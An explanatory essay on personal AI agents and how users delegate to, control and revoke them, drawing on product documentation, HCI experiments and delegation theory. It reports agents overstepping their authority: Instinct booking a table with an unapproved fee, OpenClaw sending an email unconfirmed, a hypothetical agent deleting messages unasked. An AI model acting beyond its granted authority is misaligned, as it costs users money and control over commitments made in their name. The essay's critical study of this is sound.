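# Revocable delegation and user control in personal AI agents

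## What a personal agent is and what its user hands over

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person across that person's accounts, files and devices. It reads the person's mail, fills in forms, books tables and flights, pays for things and writes to other people, often in the person's name. Several large technology companies released such agents to the public in the second half of 2026. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied for decades how people stay in control of automated systems, and the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has dealt with a human version of that problem for far longer.

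A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon returns text, and nothing else changes until the user acts on it. An agent given the same request can go on to buy the ticket. The difference lies less in the language model than in the software around it. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, divides such a system into a model and a harness, which connects the model to files, applications and websites. The harness gives the model the task and a description of the current state. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and reports the result, and the cycle repeats. By the survey's definition, a question-answering system is the minimal case because it reads material without changing it. A fuller agent changes its surroundings, and tests of agents check for that change. AndroidWorld, a test for agents that operate phones, for example, counts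 a messaging task as complete only when the phone's database contains the intended message.

Personal agents also last longer than a conversation. xAI, which makes the Grok models, writes in its account of designing Grok Bot that people treat chats as disposable, which suits questions but not a system that should remember earlier work and "take responsibility over time". Some agents start work before anyone asks. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI gives the example of a dot, its personal agent, that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

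### The products of late 2026

OpenClaw had a following among developers but had not caught on widely when the large companies' agents arrived (Oman Observer, *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*). *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites it as typical of systems that rely on explicit configuration, in which someone writes down the agent's values, constraints and memory policy, and the tools it may use. Anthropic has a competing product, Claude Cowork. Grok Bot, Muse and dots are aimed at people who would rather send a message than write a configuration, and their makers describe them in similar terms.

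xAI launched Grok Bot on August 11, 2026. Each Bot has a computer of its own in the cloud, signs in to the tools and inboxes its user already has and, according to xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), comes back only when something needs the user's approval. Approval here means the user's yes or no to a particular action or plan before the agent carries it out. A user can have a Bot's emails wait as drafts or lift that requirement for the Bot in question, but email from the Bot's own address that nobody requested in chat always waits. The manual, xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, also describes a brake. A direct message with the words "Stop now" ends the work, though it does not undo actions the Bot has already completed.

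Meta followed in September with Muse, which also runs on a dedicated cloud machine and keeps working after its user closes the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. The user chooses whether Muse may only read email or may also send it. A separate agent on the same machine, called the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. The user can review a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, and can change its access or disconnect a service at any time.

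Axios's *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a permission can cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time, and that Muse proceeds with lower-risk tasks the user has authorized before. Muse can also set up its own connections to outside services that have a public API, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*. Muse may therefore gain access to more services after its user first sets it up.

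OpenAI introduced dots on September 29 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on December 2. A dot works from a browser on its own cloud machine, and its user can link it to over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. The user gives the dot goals and defines what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The user can also pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Purchases in ChatGPT go through a feature called Wallet, which completes them with the user's approval. Plus subscribers in the United States gained Wallet in December, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*.

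All three companies say that their agent checks with the user before it does something sensitive, which usually means sending a message or doing anything that involves money. These are the makers' own descriptions, so they show what the companies promise but not how reliably the software does it. Muse also handles "low-risk" tasks without asking, and its maker largely decides which tasks count as low-risk.

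### Access, authority and discretion

Connecting a mailbox to an agent gives the agent access, which is what it can technically reach or change, whether or not the user meant to allow it. Authority is what the user has allowed the agent to do. A neighbour who is given a house key to water the plants has access to every room, but is only authorized to water the plants.

ChatGPT's settings for connected apps separate the system's authority from its access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options that run from "Always ask", where ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything, to "Allow all actions", where it performs any supported action without further prompts. In between, a user can let it read freely but have it ask before making changes, or let it take low-risk actions. These options govern how ChatGPT uses an account it can already reach, so switching from the loosest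 to the strictest narrows its authority but leaves its access unchanged. OpenAI warns that changing a permission neither disconnects the app nor revokes access already granted to the account. The user has to disconnect the account separately, in a different place.

Access also tends to be broader than the task requires. A user who connects Google apps to ChatGPT can choose fewer apps but must approve every permission requested for those apps, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. Someone who only wants help with Thursday's appointments must grant all the calendar permissions requested, then rely on the permission settings to limit what the system does with them. Access can also outlast the task. When a user signs in to a website so that ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer jobs, can finish something there, the session may stay signed in for future tasks,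 according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

A dinner reservation shows how an agent's access can exceed its authority. The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct, a personal agent from a smaller company, to find open tables. Instinct booked one, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee that he had never approved. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, retells the incident from a report in Forbes. Vogel heads EqualAI, an organization that campaigns for rules on AI governance, and uses the case to argue for narrower permissions, but the example does not depend on that argument. Instinct had the access it needed to book a table, but Yeh had asked for information, so on any ordinary reading it lacked the authority.

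The booking fell outside Instinct's discretion, meaning the choices left to the agent within its authority. Instinct had to choose which restaurants to search, for what time, and how many results to report. Those choices concerned how to do what Yeh asked. Booking a table was a different act because it made a new commitment to a third party on Yeh's behalf, even if the aim was to hold a good table before it disappeared. Other cases are less clear. "Sort out dinner for Friday" would have left Instinct much more room, and a user who says that and then objects to the booking has a weaker complaint.

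### The life of a delegation

Delegation means giving an agent a task, the authority to act on it and some freedom in how to do it. According to Xu and colleagues, a full statement of the task contains the objective, the constraints, the available resources, the permissions and the conditions for completion. Few people state all of this when they ask an agent to book a restaurant table. The grant that starts the delegation consists mostly of a sentence or two, earlier settings and assumptions the user may never have put into words.

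The agent then acts, and afterwards it reports what it did. If the record is good enough, the user can compare the result with the request and check whether the agent went too far. Muse's log serves this purpose, as do the updates that a Bot posts in its conversation with the user, which xAI describes in its *Grok Bot* documentation. But when EqualAI ran a simulated crisis at an invented company for a group of senior executives, Vogel writes, the company's audit trails were not detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent had done.

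A single errand can end when the agent reports back. Other delegations, such as watching an inbox for flight changes or looking for a cheaper internet contract, stay open because no delivery could finish them. Xu and colleagues call this dimension work persistence. It ranges from responsibility that ends when the agent delivers to responsibility that continues across stages and outside events. An open-ended instruction creates a standing delegation, which is authority that continues across tasks until it expires or the user withdraws it. For such ongoing work, Xu and colleagues add an agreed interval to the grant, along with criteria for closing or renewing it. Without an interval, the user never has to decide again, and the agent keeps its authority because nobody thought to withdraw it. A time-limited permission in Muse requires a new decision when it expires, but an open-ended instruction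 to a dot to look out for bargains does not, unless the user adds a date.

If the user does not renew the delegation, it should end in withdrawal, a word people use for several different acts. Stopping halts an agent that is running. Revocation removes the agent's authority, so that it has neither permission nor the ability to act. Undoing reverses the effects of something the agent has already done. Sending "Stop now" to a Grok Bot stops it but does not reverse anything it has done. Disconnecting an account from ChatGPT ends future access through that account, but it does not automatically delete the conversations, saved files or memories that ChatGPT built up while the account was connected. Disconnection may also not take effect immediately. One person who tested Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected her account, according to a TechCrunch report that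 Vogel cites.

Wu and colleagues describe four levels of agent autonomy and say that future systems must let users revoke what they have delegated at every level. At the lowest level, the user takes part in both the work and the decisions. At the highest, the agent runs a delegated area of life by itself, and people mainly audit afterwards, settle disputes and update its policies. Wu and colleagues think current products are between these two levels, moving from agents whose users steer the key decisions towards agents whose users step in at a few checkpoints.

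### An example: arranging a trip

Suppose a user has to attend a three-day conference in Lisbon. She connects her mailbox, calendar and payment card to a personal agent and asks it to arrange the trip for less than $1,500. Meta already lists booking travel among Muse's tasks, and OpenAI says the same of dots, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

She has given the agent broad access. Her mailbox contains the conference invitation, but also years of private correspondence and password-reset messages for her other accounts. If the agent can edit her calendar, it can move meetings that involve other people. The agent can use the card to buy a flight or anything else within the card's limit. Muse can pay with a single-use card number, which helps protect the real number from theft but doesn't restrict what the agent may buy.

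How much authority she has given the agent is harder to infer from the request. It surely covers booking a flight and a hotel, but it may or may not cover a non-refundable fare, travel insurance, or an email asking the organizers for a different speaking slot. Within that authority, the agent can choose the airline, the departure time and the part of town. The trip may also conflict with her other commitments. Wu and colleagues imagine a work trip that clashes with a parent–teacher meeting the user promised weeks ago to attend. They suggest that the agent first look for a later departure and, if neither commitment can move, ask the user what to do. An agent that cancelled the meeting on its own would finish the booking faster, but it would make a decision about her family that she never meant to delegate.

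The delegation continues after the tickets arrive. Airlines change their schedules, so she will probably want the agent to keep watching her mail until she travels, and that is a standing delegation. After she gets home, the mailbox, calendar and card stay connected until she disconnects them or the connections expire.

Her trip raises four questions about personal agents in general. What access and authority did she hand over? When carrying out her request turns into choosing for her, who decides? Can she stop the agent halfway, and afterwards take back what she gave it? And is the agent in some sense part of her? The last question comes from marketing as much as from philosophy. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has sections headed "Dots are an extension of you" and "You're always in control". On the extension view, which holds that a personal agent is part of its user, buying the non-refundable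 ticket to Lisbon is her own act, even if she first learns of it from the confirmation email.

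## Being in control and feeling in control

When OpenAI tells users of its dots "You're always in control", it could mean control of the aim, the steps or the outcome. The woman travelling to Lisbon controls the aim if she decides the agent's goal, which is to get her to the conference for less than $1,500. She controls the steps if she decides how the agent pursues that goal, or can intervene along the way. She controls the outcome if she would have ended up with a different trip had she wanted one.

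A user can control the steps an agent takes without controlling the outcome. If she dictates every click while booking a trip, the fare can still jump before she pays. The agent may also book the trip she would have picked herself without her having any say in the steps. Even then, the good result doesn't prove that she controlled the outcome. An agent that always books the cheapest morning flight will please anyone who likes cheap morning flights, but it will book the same flight for someone who hates them. People who delegate deliberately give up control over the steps to save time, and hope to keep control over the outcome.

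### A dead button and a forgotten cap

Coyle, Moore and colleagues, in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), distinguish controlling an action from the experience of controlling it, which psychologists call the sense of agency. This sense includes both a person's feeling at the time that she is causing an action or its outcome and her later judgment that she caused it. The word "agency" alone blurs the distinction between control and the experience of it. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on human-computer interaction and found the word used for the experience of causing an outcome, for material influence on a situation, and for the experience that outcomes fit what a person wants.

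Suppose a bug prevents the pause button in the agent's app from pausing the agent. The traveller presses the button and it turns grey. The agent had just finished searching for hotels, so it would have sat idle for the next hour anyway. She feels in control, but pressing the button had no effect on the agent. She will discover the fault only when she presses the button to stop the agent from doing something.

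Now suppose she set a $1,500 limit on the agent's payments months ago and has forgotten about it. The agent finds a trip for $1,320, so the limit never comes into play and she has no sense of being in control. She still has some control over the outcome, because a payment of $1,900 would have failed, but it is narrow, since the agent can spend the $1,320 on a terrible hotel. If the company had set the limit without her knowledge, it would still restrain the agent, but the decision would be the company's, and she couldn't change the limit because she wouldn't know it existed.

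So a user's confidence or unease is poor evidence of whether her controls work. Someone has to test the software to learn whether they work, and ask the user or use a subtler measure to learn how she feels.

### The debate of 1997

At two conferences in early 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated how much control users should hand to software. A magazine printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), which agent researchers still cite.

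Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, act in small, fast, reversible steps, and see the effect at once. He showed the audience FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Moving a slider removed the films that were too long, and the display updated within a tenth of a second. Titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained.

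Shneiderman based his argument partly on human vision. People take in a great deal at a glance and notice things nobody thought to look for. When his group plotted 4,700 juvenile justice cases, odd yellow lines turned out to represent groups of young people brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. He also held that users want predictable software and want to feel that they did the job themselves. In the conference's announcement, CHI 97 (1997), his side's view was that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. He cared most about responsibility. He thought that people who feel in control can answer for their decisions, whereas talk of intelligent agents encourages everyone to blame the computer.

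Maes argued that overloaded people eventually have to delegate. The web was changing constantly and had too little structure for anyone to map, most new users had no training, and people had more and more to keep track of. Her agents would know a user's habits, take the initiative, adapt as the user's interests changed, and keep running while the user did something else. She added that people simply don't want to do some jobs, however good the interface. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't fix it. She would set the aim and happily leave the details to a mechanic, as long as the car came back in reasonable shape and she saved time.

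Kasbah, one of her lab's projects, closely resembles the forgotten spending cap. A user could tell a Kasbah agent to sell a CD, starting at $12, going no lower than $9, and waiting most of two months before cutting the price. The agent then haggled with buyers or their agents. The seller saw none of the haggling but still controlled the worst result, because the agent could not sell below $9.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer together. Maes insisted that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. She said she had worked only on problems where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", that software may adapt in ways the user doesn't see, as a car engine adjusts to temperature, as long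 as what the user does see stays predictable.

Neither Shneiderman nor Maes kept felt and actual control apart for long. Shneiderman said that his displays give users the feeling of being in control and that they can "therefore" be responsible for their decisions. The dead button shows that this doesn't follow, since it gives users the feeling but leaves them nothing to be responsible for. Maes did speak of a user who "has control when he or she wants it", but she stressed that users must never feel out of control, and an MIT Media Lab slide on the problem has the same wording. A company could meet that requirement with a reassuring screen, even if users had no actual control.

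### What today's agents bear out

Maes was right about the pressure to delegate, and the personal agents of 2026 fit her description closely. People now instruct agents in ordinary sentences, although Shneiderman had good evidence in 1997 for concluding that natural language had failed as a way to operate computers. But Maes's restriction to minor mistakes no longer holds either. Agents now send email and spend money, so unpredictability can do more harm than it did when the worst case was a dull web page. This makes Shneiderman's demand for predictable software more pressing than when he made it.

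Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with invented files and a test email account. The students rated the results at least 4.3 out of 5 on four of the tasks. On the fifth, OpenClaw wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to them first. They still rated the result 3.7, but their trust fell to 3.1, the lowest for any task, and their wish for the agent to ask first rose to 4.65. All 20 mentioned that it had not asked for confirmation. On a scheduling task, eight were surprised that the agent had also saved a file.

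Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret" and attribute it to an agent acting beyond what its user would have authorized. The email fits that explanation less clearly, because the task was to have the agent draft and send it. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a person to read it. The students had kept control over the aim but lost control over a step they cared about, and they noticed which step only after the agent had taken it. This supports Shneiderman on predictability, but it hardly supports doing everything by hand. Of 64 students who answered a screening survey, 5% preferred full manual control, 6% preferred full delegation, and most wanted something in between. All of this evidence comes from one university, and mainly from people who study computing.

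Making the agent's work visible is harder than it was with FilmFinder. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) gave 31 people simple tasks to do with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Participants mostly finished the tasks and were generally impressed, but they often misunderstood what the agents could do, and the agents overwhelmed them with messages. Shneiderman's displays worked because a person could see the whole picture at once and change it with one movement. A long stream of progress reports gives the user a lot to read and very little control over the agent.

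### How to measure a feeling of control

Shneiderman closed the debate by asking both camps for experiments with real users. Researchers can test felt control by asking people whether they caused something, which captures their judgement after the fact. The feeling at the moment of acting is harder to measure, so psychologists often use an effect called intentional binding. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002 that people perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were. When something else moves the person's finger, the movement and its effect seem further apart.

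Coyle and colleagues, who brought the measure into human-computer interaction, describe two ways of using it. In one, the participant watches a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds, presses a button at any moment, and hears a beep a quarter of a second later. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed, or when she heard the beep. In comparison trials, she presses and hears no beep, or hears a beep without pressing. Binding is how much later the press seems than in those trials, plus how much earlier the beep seems. With an ordinary keypad, the press shifted by about 7 milliseconds and the beep by 36, a total of 43. When participants tapped their own forearm instead, the total rose to 109.

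In the other method, interval estimation, participants estimate how many milliseconds passed between the action and its effect, without watching a clock. Someone who answers 350 ms when the actual interval was 400 ms has an error of −50 ms, and a more negative error indicates stronger binding. This method is quicker and lets participants look elsewhere, but it is less robust and is better for comparing conditions than for measuring binding in any one of them.

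Researchers disagree about what binding reflects. According to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding*, a growing body of work ties it to causation, whether or not anybody intended the cause. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that found about as much binding without an intended action as with one. Binding can also diverge from people's own reports within a single experiment. In *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency*, participants reported more agency on the harder trials, without a corresponding change in binding. Binding is better treated as a rough sign of felt control, used alongside a direct question, than as a precise measure of it.

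### When the computer helps

In a second experiment, Coyle and colleagues had 24 people move a mouse pointer to a target while software pulled the pointer towards it. The average error in estimating the interval was about −17 milliseconds with no help and −16 with mild help. It rose to +10 with medium help, and strong help made no further difference. Assistance apparently did not reduce people's sense of agency until it passed a tipping point, although their comments indicated that they had noticed even mild help. The overall effect was only just significant, so the exact location of the tipping point is uncertain.

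Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found a steadier decline. Thirteen people in a flight simulator had to steer around other aircraft. With the least automation, they chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to carry it out. At successive levels, the autopilot took over the choice, then the dialling, and finally the button press. Binding and judgement declined together with each step towards full automation, as participants perceived a longer gap between the command and its result and gave themselves less credit for avoiding the collision.

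Later work suggests that more automation does not always reduce people's sense of control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked 60 people in two experiments to keep a cursor on a moving target with a joystick. Participants were not told that software was reducing their tracking error by anywhere from a third to 100%. They felt more in control with moderate help than with none, and their sense of control began to decline only when automation passed 90%. At 100%, the joystick had no effect, and participants rated their control lower than when they had done all the steering, even though they rated their performance higher. Because they moved the joystick continuously, they had far more chances to notice that the cursor wasn't responding than someone who presses a pause button once a month.

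The two results are compatible if people's sense of control depends as much on taking part as on how much help they get. Berberian's pilots lost whole stages of the task, while Ueda's participants kept steering throughout and saw themselves succeed, so they felt more in control even though they had less actual control over the cursor. An agent might have the same effect if it lets its user choose between two hotel photos every few minutes but settles the price, dates and cancellation terms alone.

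Users may also feel less in control when a third party is involved. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) reports a survey of 21 people about household robots, in which having a third party program or operate the robot lowered users' sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. The sample is small and the robots did chores, but personal agents also involve a third party, the company that runs them.

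### How much adjustment people ask for

People are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can change its output, and how much they can change it matters little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and they knew the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

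In a second study, with 816 people online, Dietvorst and colleagues reduced how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could move a forecast by 10 points, 71% at 5 points and 68% at 2 points. Two points is a very small correction to a model that misses by 17.5, and participants with that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average. They also predicted better than the group that could not adjust them, because more of them relied on the model.

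A small amount of real control made people almost as willing to use the model as a larger amount did. They benefited from using it because it was better than they were at a question with a correct answer. A personal agent, however, often has to guess what its user would like, which the user knows better than the agent does. If being able to make slight adjustments leads her to accept an agent that guesses poorly, she has gained little control over the outcome and may have lost a reason to seek more.

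### Giving the command and leaving the rest

In the experiments on help, people still worked alongside the software, whereas delegation is closer to giving an order. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* recounts earlier experiments with human pairs, which found that people feel less agency when they order someone else to act than when they act themselves. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) tested what happens to that feeling when people give the order to a computer.

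Their first experiment ran online, and they analysed data from 35 people. A participant pressed a key and heard a beep 200 to 700 milliseconds later. After another 300 to 700 milliseconds a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and 200 to 700 milliseconds after that a square on the screen moved in that direction. In half the trials the participant pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated her choice. In the other half she pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. After each of 120 trials she estimated the time from key press to beep, from beep to voice, or from voice to movement.

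Participants underestimated the time from key press to beep, which indicates binding. Their estimates of the time from beep to voice showed no clear error in either direction, and they overestimated the time from voice to movement. Choosing the direction did not affect any of these estimates. Didion and colleagues saw two weaknesses in their design. The beep separated the command from the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went.

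The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, removed the beep and turned the task into a game. The voice now followed the key press by 300 to 700 milliseconds, and 200 to 600 milliseconds after that a ghost moved left or right, which won or lost the participant ten points. When participants could choose the direction, they went for the points 99% of the time, which shows they were following the game. Binding appeared between the key press and the voice, where the average error was −42 milliseconds. Between the voice and the ghost's movement, the average error was +31 milliseconds, which did not differ reliably from zero. Again, choosing the direction had no effect on the estimates.

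After every 18 trials, participants rated from 0 to 4 how far they had caused the ghost to move. They mostly credited themselves when they had chosen the direction, but mostly did not when they had pressed the space bar, even if the ghost had won points. They felt that they had caused the computer's response but not the final outcome, yet they judged that they had caused the outcome when their command had specified it.

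The finding about judgement is more solid. Before testing for binding, Didion and colleagues statistically removed the effect of each interval's true length and analysed the errors that remained. These adjusted errors average close to zero across an experiment, so zero represents the typical error, not a perfect estimate. The difference between the intervals is therefore better supported than the conclusion that one showed binding and the other showed none, although the researchers report a similar pattern in the unadjusted errors. Nobody estimated the whole interval from the key press to the ghost's movement. The interval without binding began with the computer's voice, so it is an odd measure of a person's feeling about her own act.

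### From a ghost to a trip to Lisbon

The ghost moved less than a second and a half after the key press, and Berberian's longest delay was 2.25 seconds. A personal agent may report a booking hours after the request, and asking its user to estimate that interval in milliseconds would be uninformative. The binding results are therefore at most an analogy for long errands. Didion and colleagues list personal agents among the cases that their simple task cannot settle.

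People can be asked for a judgement at any time, so that half of the finding has a better chance of carrying over to agents. Pressing the arrow key resembles asking an agent to "Book the Hotel Avenida for three nights", and pressing the space bar resembles asking it to "Sort out Lisbon". If the pattern holds, the traveller would see the first booking as her own doing more readily than the second. But the arrow key fixed the result completely and the space bar left it to chance, while most requests to an agent lie in between. The user fixes the city and the budget, and the agent chooses the rest for reasons she may never see. The experiment doesn't show how much of an outcome a command must specify before people see the outcome as their own doing, or what they do when part of it goes wrong.

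Didion and colleagues recommend that designers stop relying on instinct and add some friction, so that people pause to consider their responsibility when they instruct a computer. In the game, reflection gave the right answer, because the people who claimed to have steered the ghost had in fact steered it, but reflection can also go wrong. In an older experiment they describe, by Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall, people who shared a task with a computer judged that they had caused the outcome when the experimenters told them so. A personal agent writes its own account of what happened, so a user who reads "I booked the hotel you wanted" may come to believe that she chose a hotel she had never heard of.

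## What delegation transfers and how agents exceed it

Whether the traveller chose her hotel depends partly on what she gave the agent when she typed her request. When she asks it to arrange the trip, she delegates, giving it a task, the authority to act and some freedom to decide how. Other ways of getting help can lack some of these. If she compares fares on a travel site, she is using a tool, because she picks every step herself. If she asks the agent which hotels are near the conference, she is asking for advice, so the agent does some work but has no authority to change anything. If she tells it to buy a particular ticket at a particular price, she is giving an order, which carries authority but almost no freedom.

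Instinct exceeded its authority when it booked a table that Jason Yeh had only asked about, and an agent can do the same even when its user loses nothing. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user, Emily, who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. The deleted messages were promotions, so Emily has lost nothing of value, but the agent made a decision she wanted to make herself.

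Delegating also takes effort. Lewis and Milewski (1997), in *Delegating to software agents*, contrasted software that people use as a tool with software that they entrust with a task and then monitor and evaluate. They thought the change from using tools to delegating would be dramatic, because people find delegation difficult and often avoid it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use the term delegation overhead for the combined effort of negotiating a task, specifying it and checking the result. They conclude that a short, predictable task with little at stake may not be worth delegating. For example, typing one meeting into a calendar is quicker than explaining it to an agent and checking that it got the date right.

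### Weak and strict, closed and open

In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argued that software agents need a theory of delegation because one of the main meanings of "agent" is something that acts on another's behalf. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, they define A as delegating to B when A needs or likes something that B does and includes it in A's own plan. The task consists of an action and its intended result.

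In weak delegation, A and B have no agreement. The traveller delegates weakly if she doesn't look up the way to the conference because a colleague on the same flight knows it and she plans to follow him. She wants to get there, believes he will get there in time and prefers to rely on him. He may not know she is following him. In strict delegation, B knows that A is relying on it and accepts the task. Both then believe that A wants the result and that B can achieve it, and B has made a commitment to A.

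*Delegation as a communicative act* defines delegation more narrowly, as something a person does by communicating with the one who is to act, so following a colleague out of the airport would not qualify. The narrower definition suits personal agents better because an agent's authority has to come from something its user expressed. Mateescu adds, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, that using a system or accepting a platform's general terms is not enough to authorize what the system does.

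Strict delegation requires B to have beliefs and to commit itself, and it is doubtful that software does either in the full sense. A request to a personal agent may therefore only resemble strict delegation, even when the agent replies that it will take care of the task. When an agent says "I'll book it", the statement is closer to a forecast of what the system will do than to a colleague's promise. Users therefore need evidence of how often such forecasts come true.

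Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish tasks by how much A specifies. In closed delegation, A specifies the task completely and expects B only to carry it out, as in an order. In open delegation, A gives only a result or a loosely described action and leaves the rest to B's discretion. An instruction can even leave open whether to act. Given "Rebook me if something better comes up", the agent has to decide what counts as better.

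### Why a short instruction leaves so much open

A user who tells an agent to "arrange my trip to the Lisbon conference for less than $1,500" leaves it to choose the airline, departure airport, departure time, stopovers, luggage allowance, part of town and whether breakfast is included. If the agent faces ten such choices with three possible answers each, it can put together 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, different trips. Some will cost too much, but thousands may still fit the request. If the user adds a sentence that settles two of the choices, 6,561 combinations remain.

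She could write a much longer instruction, but she would then be doing much of the planning herself. She also doesn't know enough to write a complete one. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that people leave tasks open partly because carrying them out takes local, up-to-date knowledge they lack. She can't say which flight to take before she knows which flights have seats. Even if she tells the agent to buy seat 14C on the morning flight, someone else may have just taken it, and the agent must then stop, ask or pick another seat. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that delegating to an autonomous agent always involves some openness, if only because the agent has to monitor and adjust its own actions.

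Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues note in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that an agent may misunderstand or ignore a user's stated preferences, so the user also needs a way to check how the agent interpreted them.

An agent with discretion can also try to help its user by doing something other than what she asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify such help by how far it departs from the request. Suppose the traveller asks for a direct flight to Lisbon and a hotel.

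| Kind of help | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Does what she asked | Books a direct flight and a hotel |
| Over-help | Does what she asked, and more | Also reserves a restaurant for the first evening |
| Critical help | Achieves the result in a different way | Flies her to Porto and books a train from there |
| Critical over-help | Changes the plan and adds to it | Books the Porto route and the restaurant |
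| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest she overlooked instead of the task | Books nothing, because her calendar shows a hospital appointment that week |

People often welcome this kind of initiative, and Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most of the resulting conflicts to be easy to settle. The serious ones arise when the change upsets a part of the plan that the agent can't see, such as a dinner a colleague has already arranged, or when the agent wasn't entitled to make the change. In their sense, B is entitled to do something when both sides know that A is committed "not to oppose, not to be astonished" if B does it. By this test, the traveller's surprise at a restaurant booking is some evidence that she never authorized it, though she may have forgotten that she did.

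### What passes with the task

Most of the work passes to the agent, but explaining the task and checking the result do not pass automatically. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the delegator can keep the checking, give it to the agent, give it to a third party, or drop it. A traveller who relies on the agent's message "Your hotel is booked" has left the checking to the same agent that made the booking.

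When the traveller delegates, she gives the agent permission to act alongside her, within limits she may not have spelled out. She keeps her own authority, although Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation as a transfer of authority. She can still book a hotel herself, and if she does so without telling the agent, she may end up with two bookings.

Responsibility is the hardest of these to hand over. Tomašev and colleagues list it with accountability among the things good delegation transfers. Mateescu says that delegation in organizations redistributes responsibility without removing it. An employee has to answer for doing the job properly, and the manager still has to answer for choosing and supervising the employee. This works because an employee has something to lose. A personal agent can explain or apologize for a mistake, but it has no money of its own to cover a cancellation fee.

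"Responsibility" can mean the job of getting something done or the duty to answer for how it turns out. A user can hand the job to an agent, but people or companies must still answer for the result, and she may be one of them even if she assumes the agent is now responsible. Her share probably depends on how she worded the request, what the maker promised and what went wrong. Tomašev and colleagues warn that responsibility can spread across a system until nobody can tell who is culpable, and they find existing liability arrangements unsatisfactory.

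Tomašev and colleagues also suggest why agents might exceed their authority. They borrow the idea of a zone of indifference from research on organizations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. In current AI systems, they argue, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with anything that doesn't clearly violate them. Booking a non-refundable room violates no safety rule, so safety training wouldn't lead the agent to consider whether its user wanted one.

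### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to study how agents fail the people who delegate to them. They collected 163,487 posts from eight communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They built a list of failures from 120 posts, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds they had missed until it found no more, which brought the list to 23 kinds. A classifier found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. In one example of delegation overhead, a user complained that an agent strayed from its instructions so often that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

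Failures to respect the limits of the agent's role made up 15.7% of the total. The two most common were working outside the task (7.5%) and taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%). The group also includes agents that asked too often, which doesn't exceed their authority. Without those cases, the share is about 14.4%.

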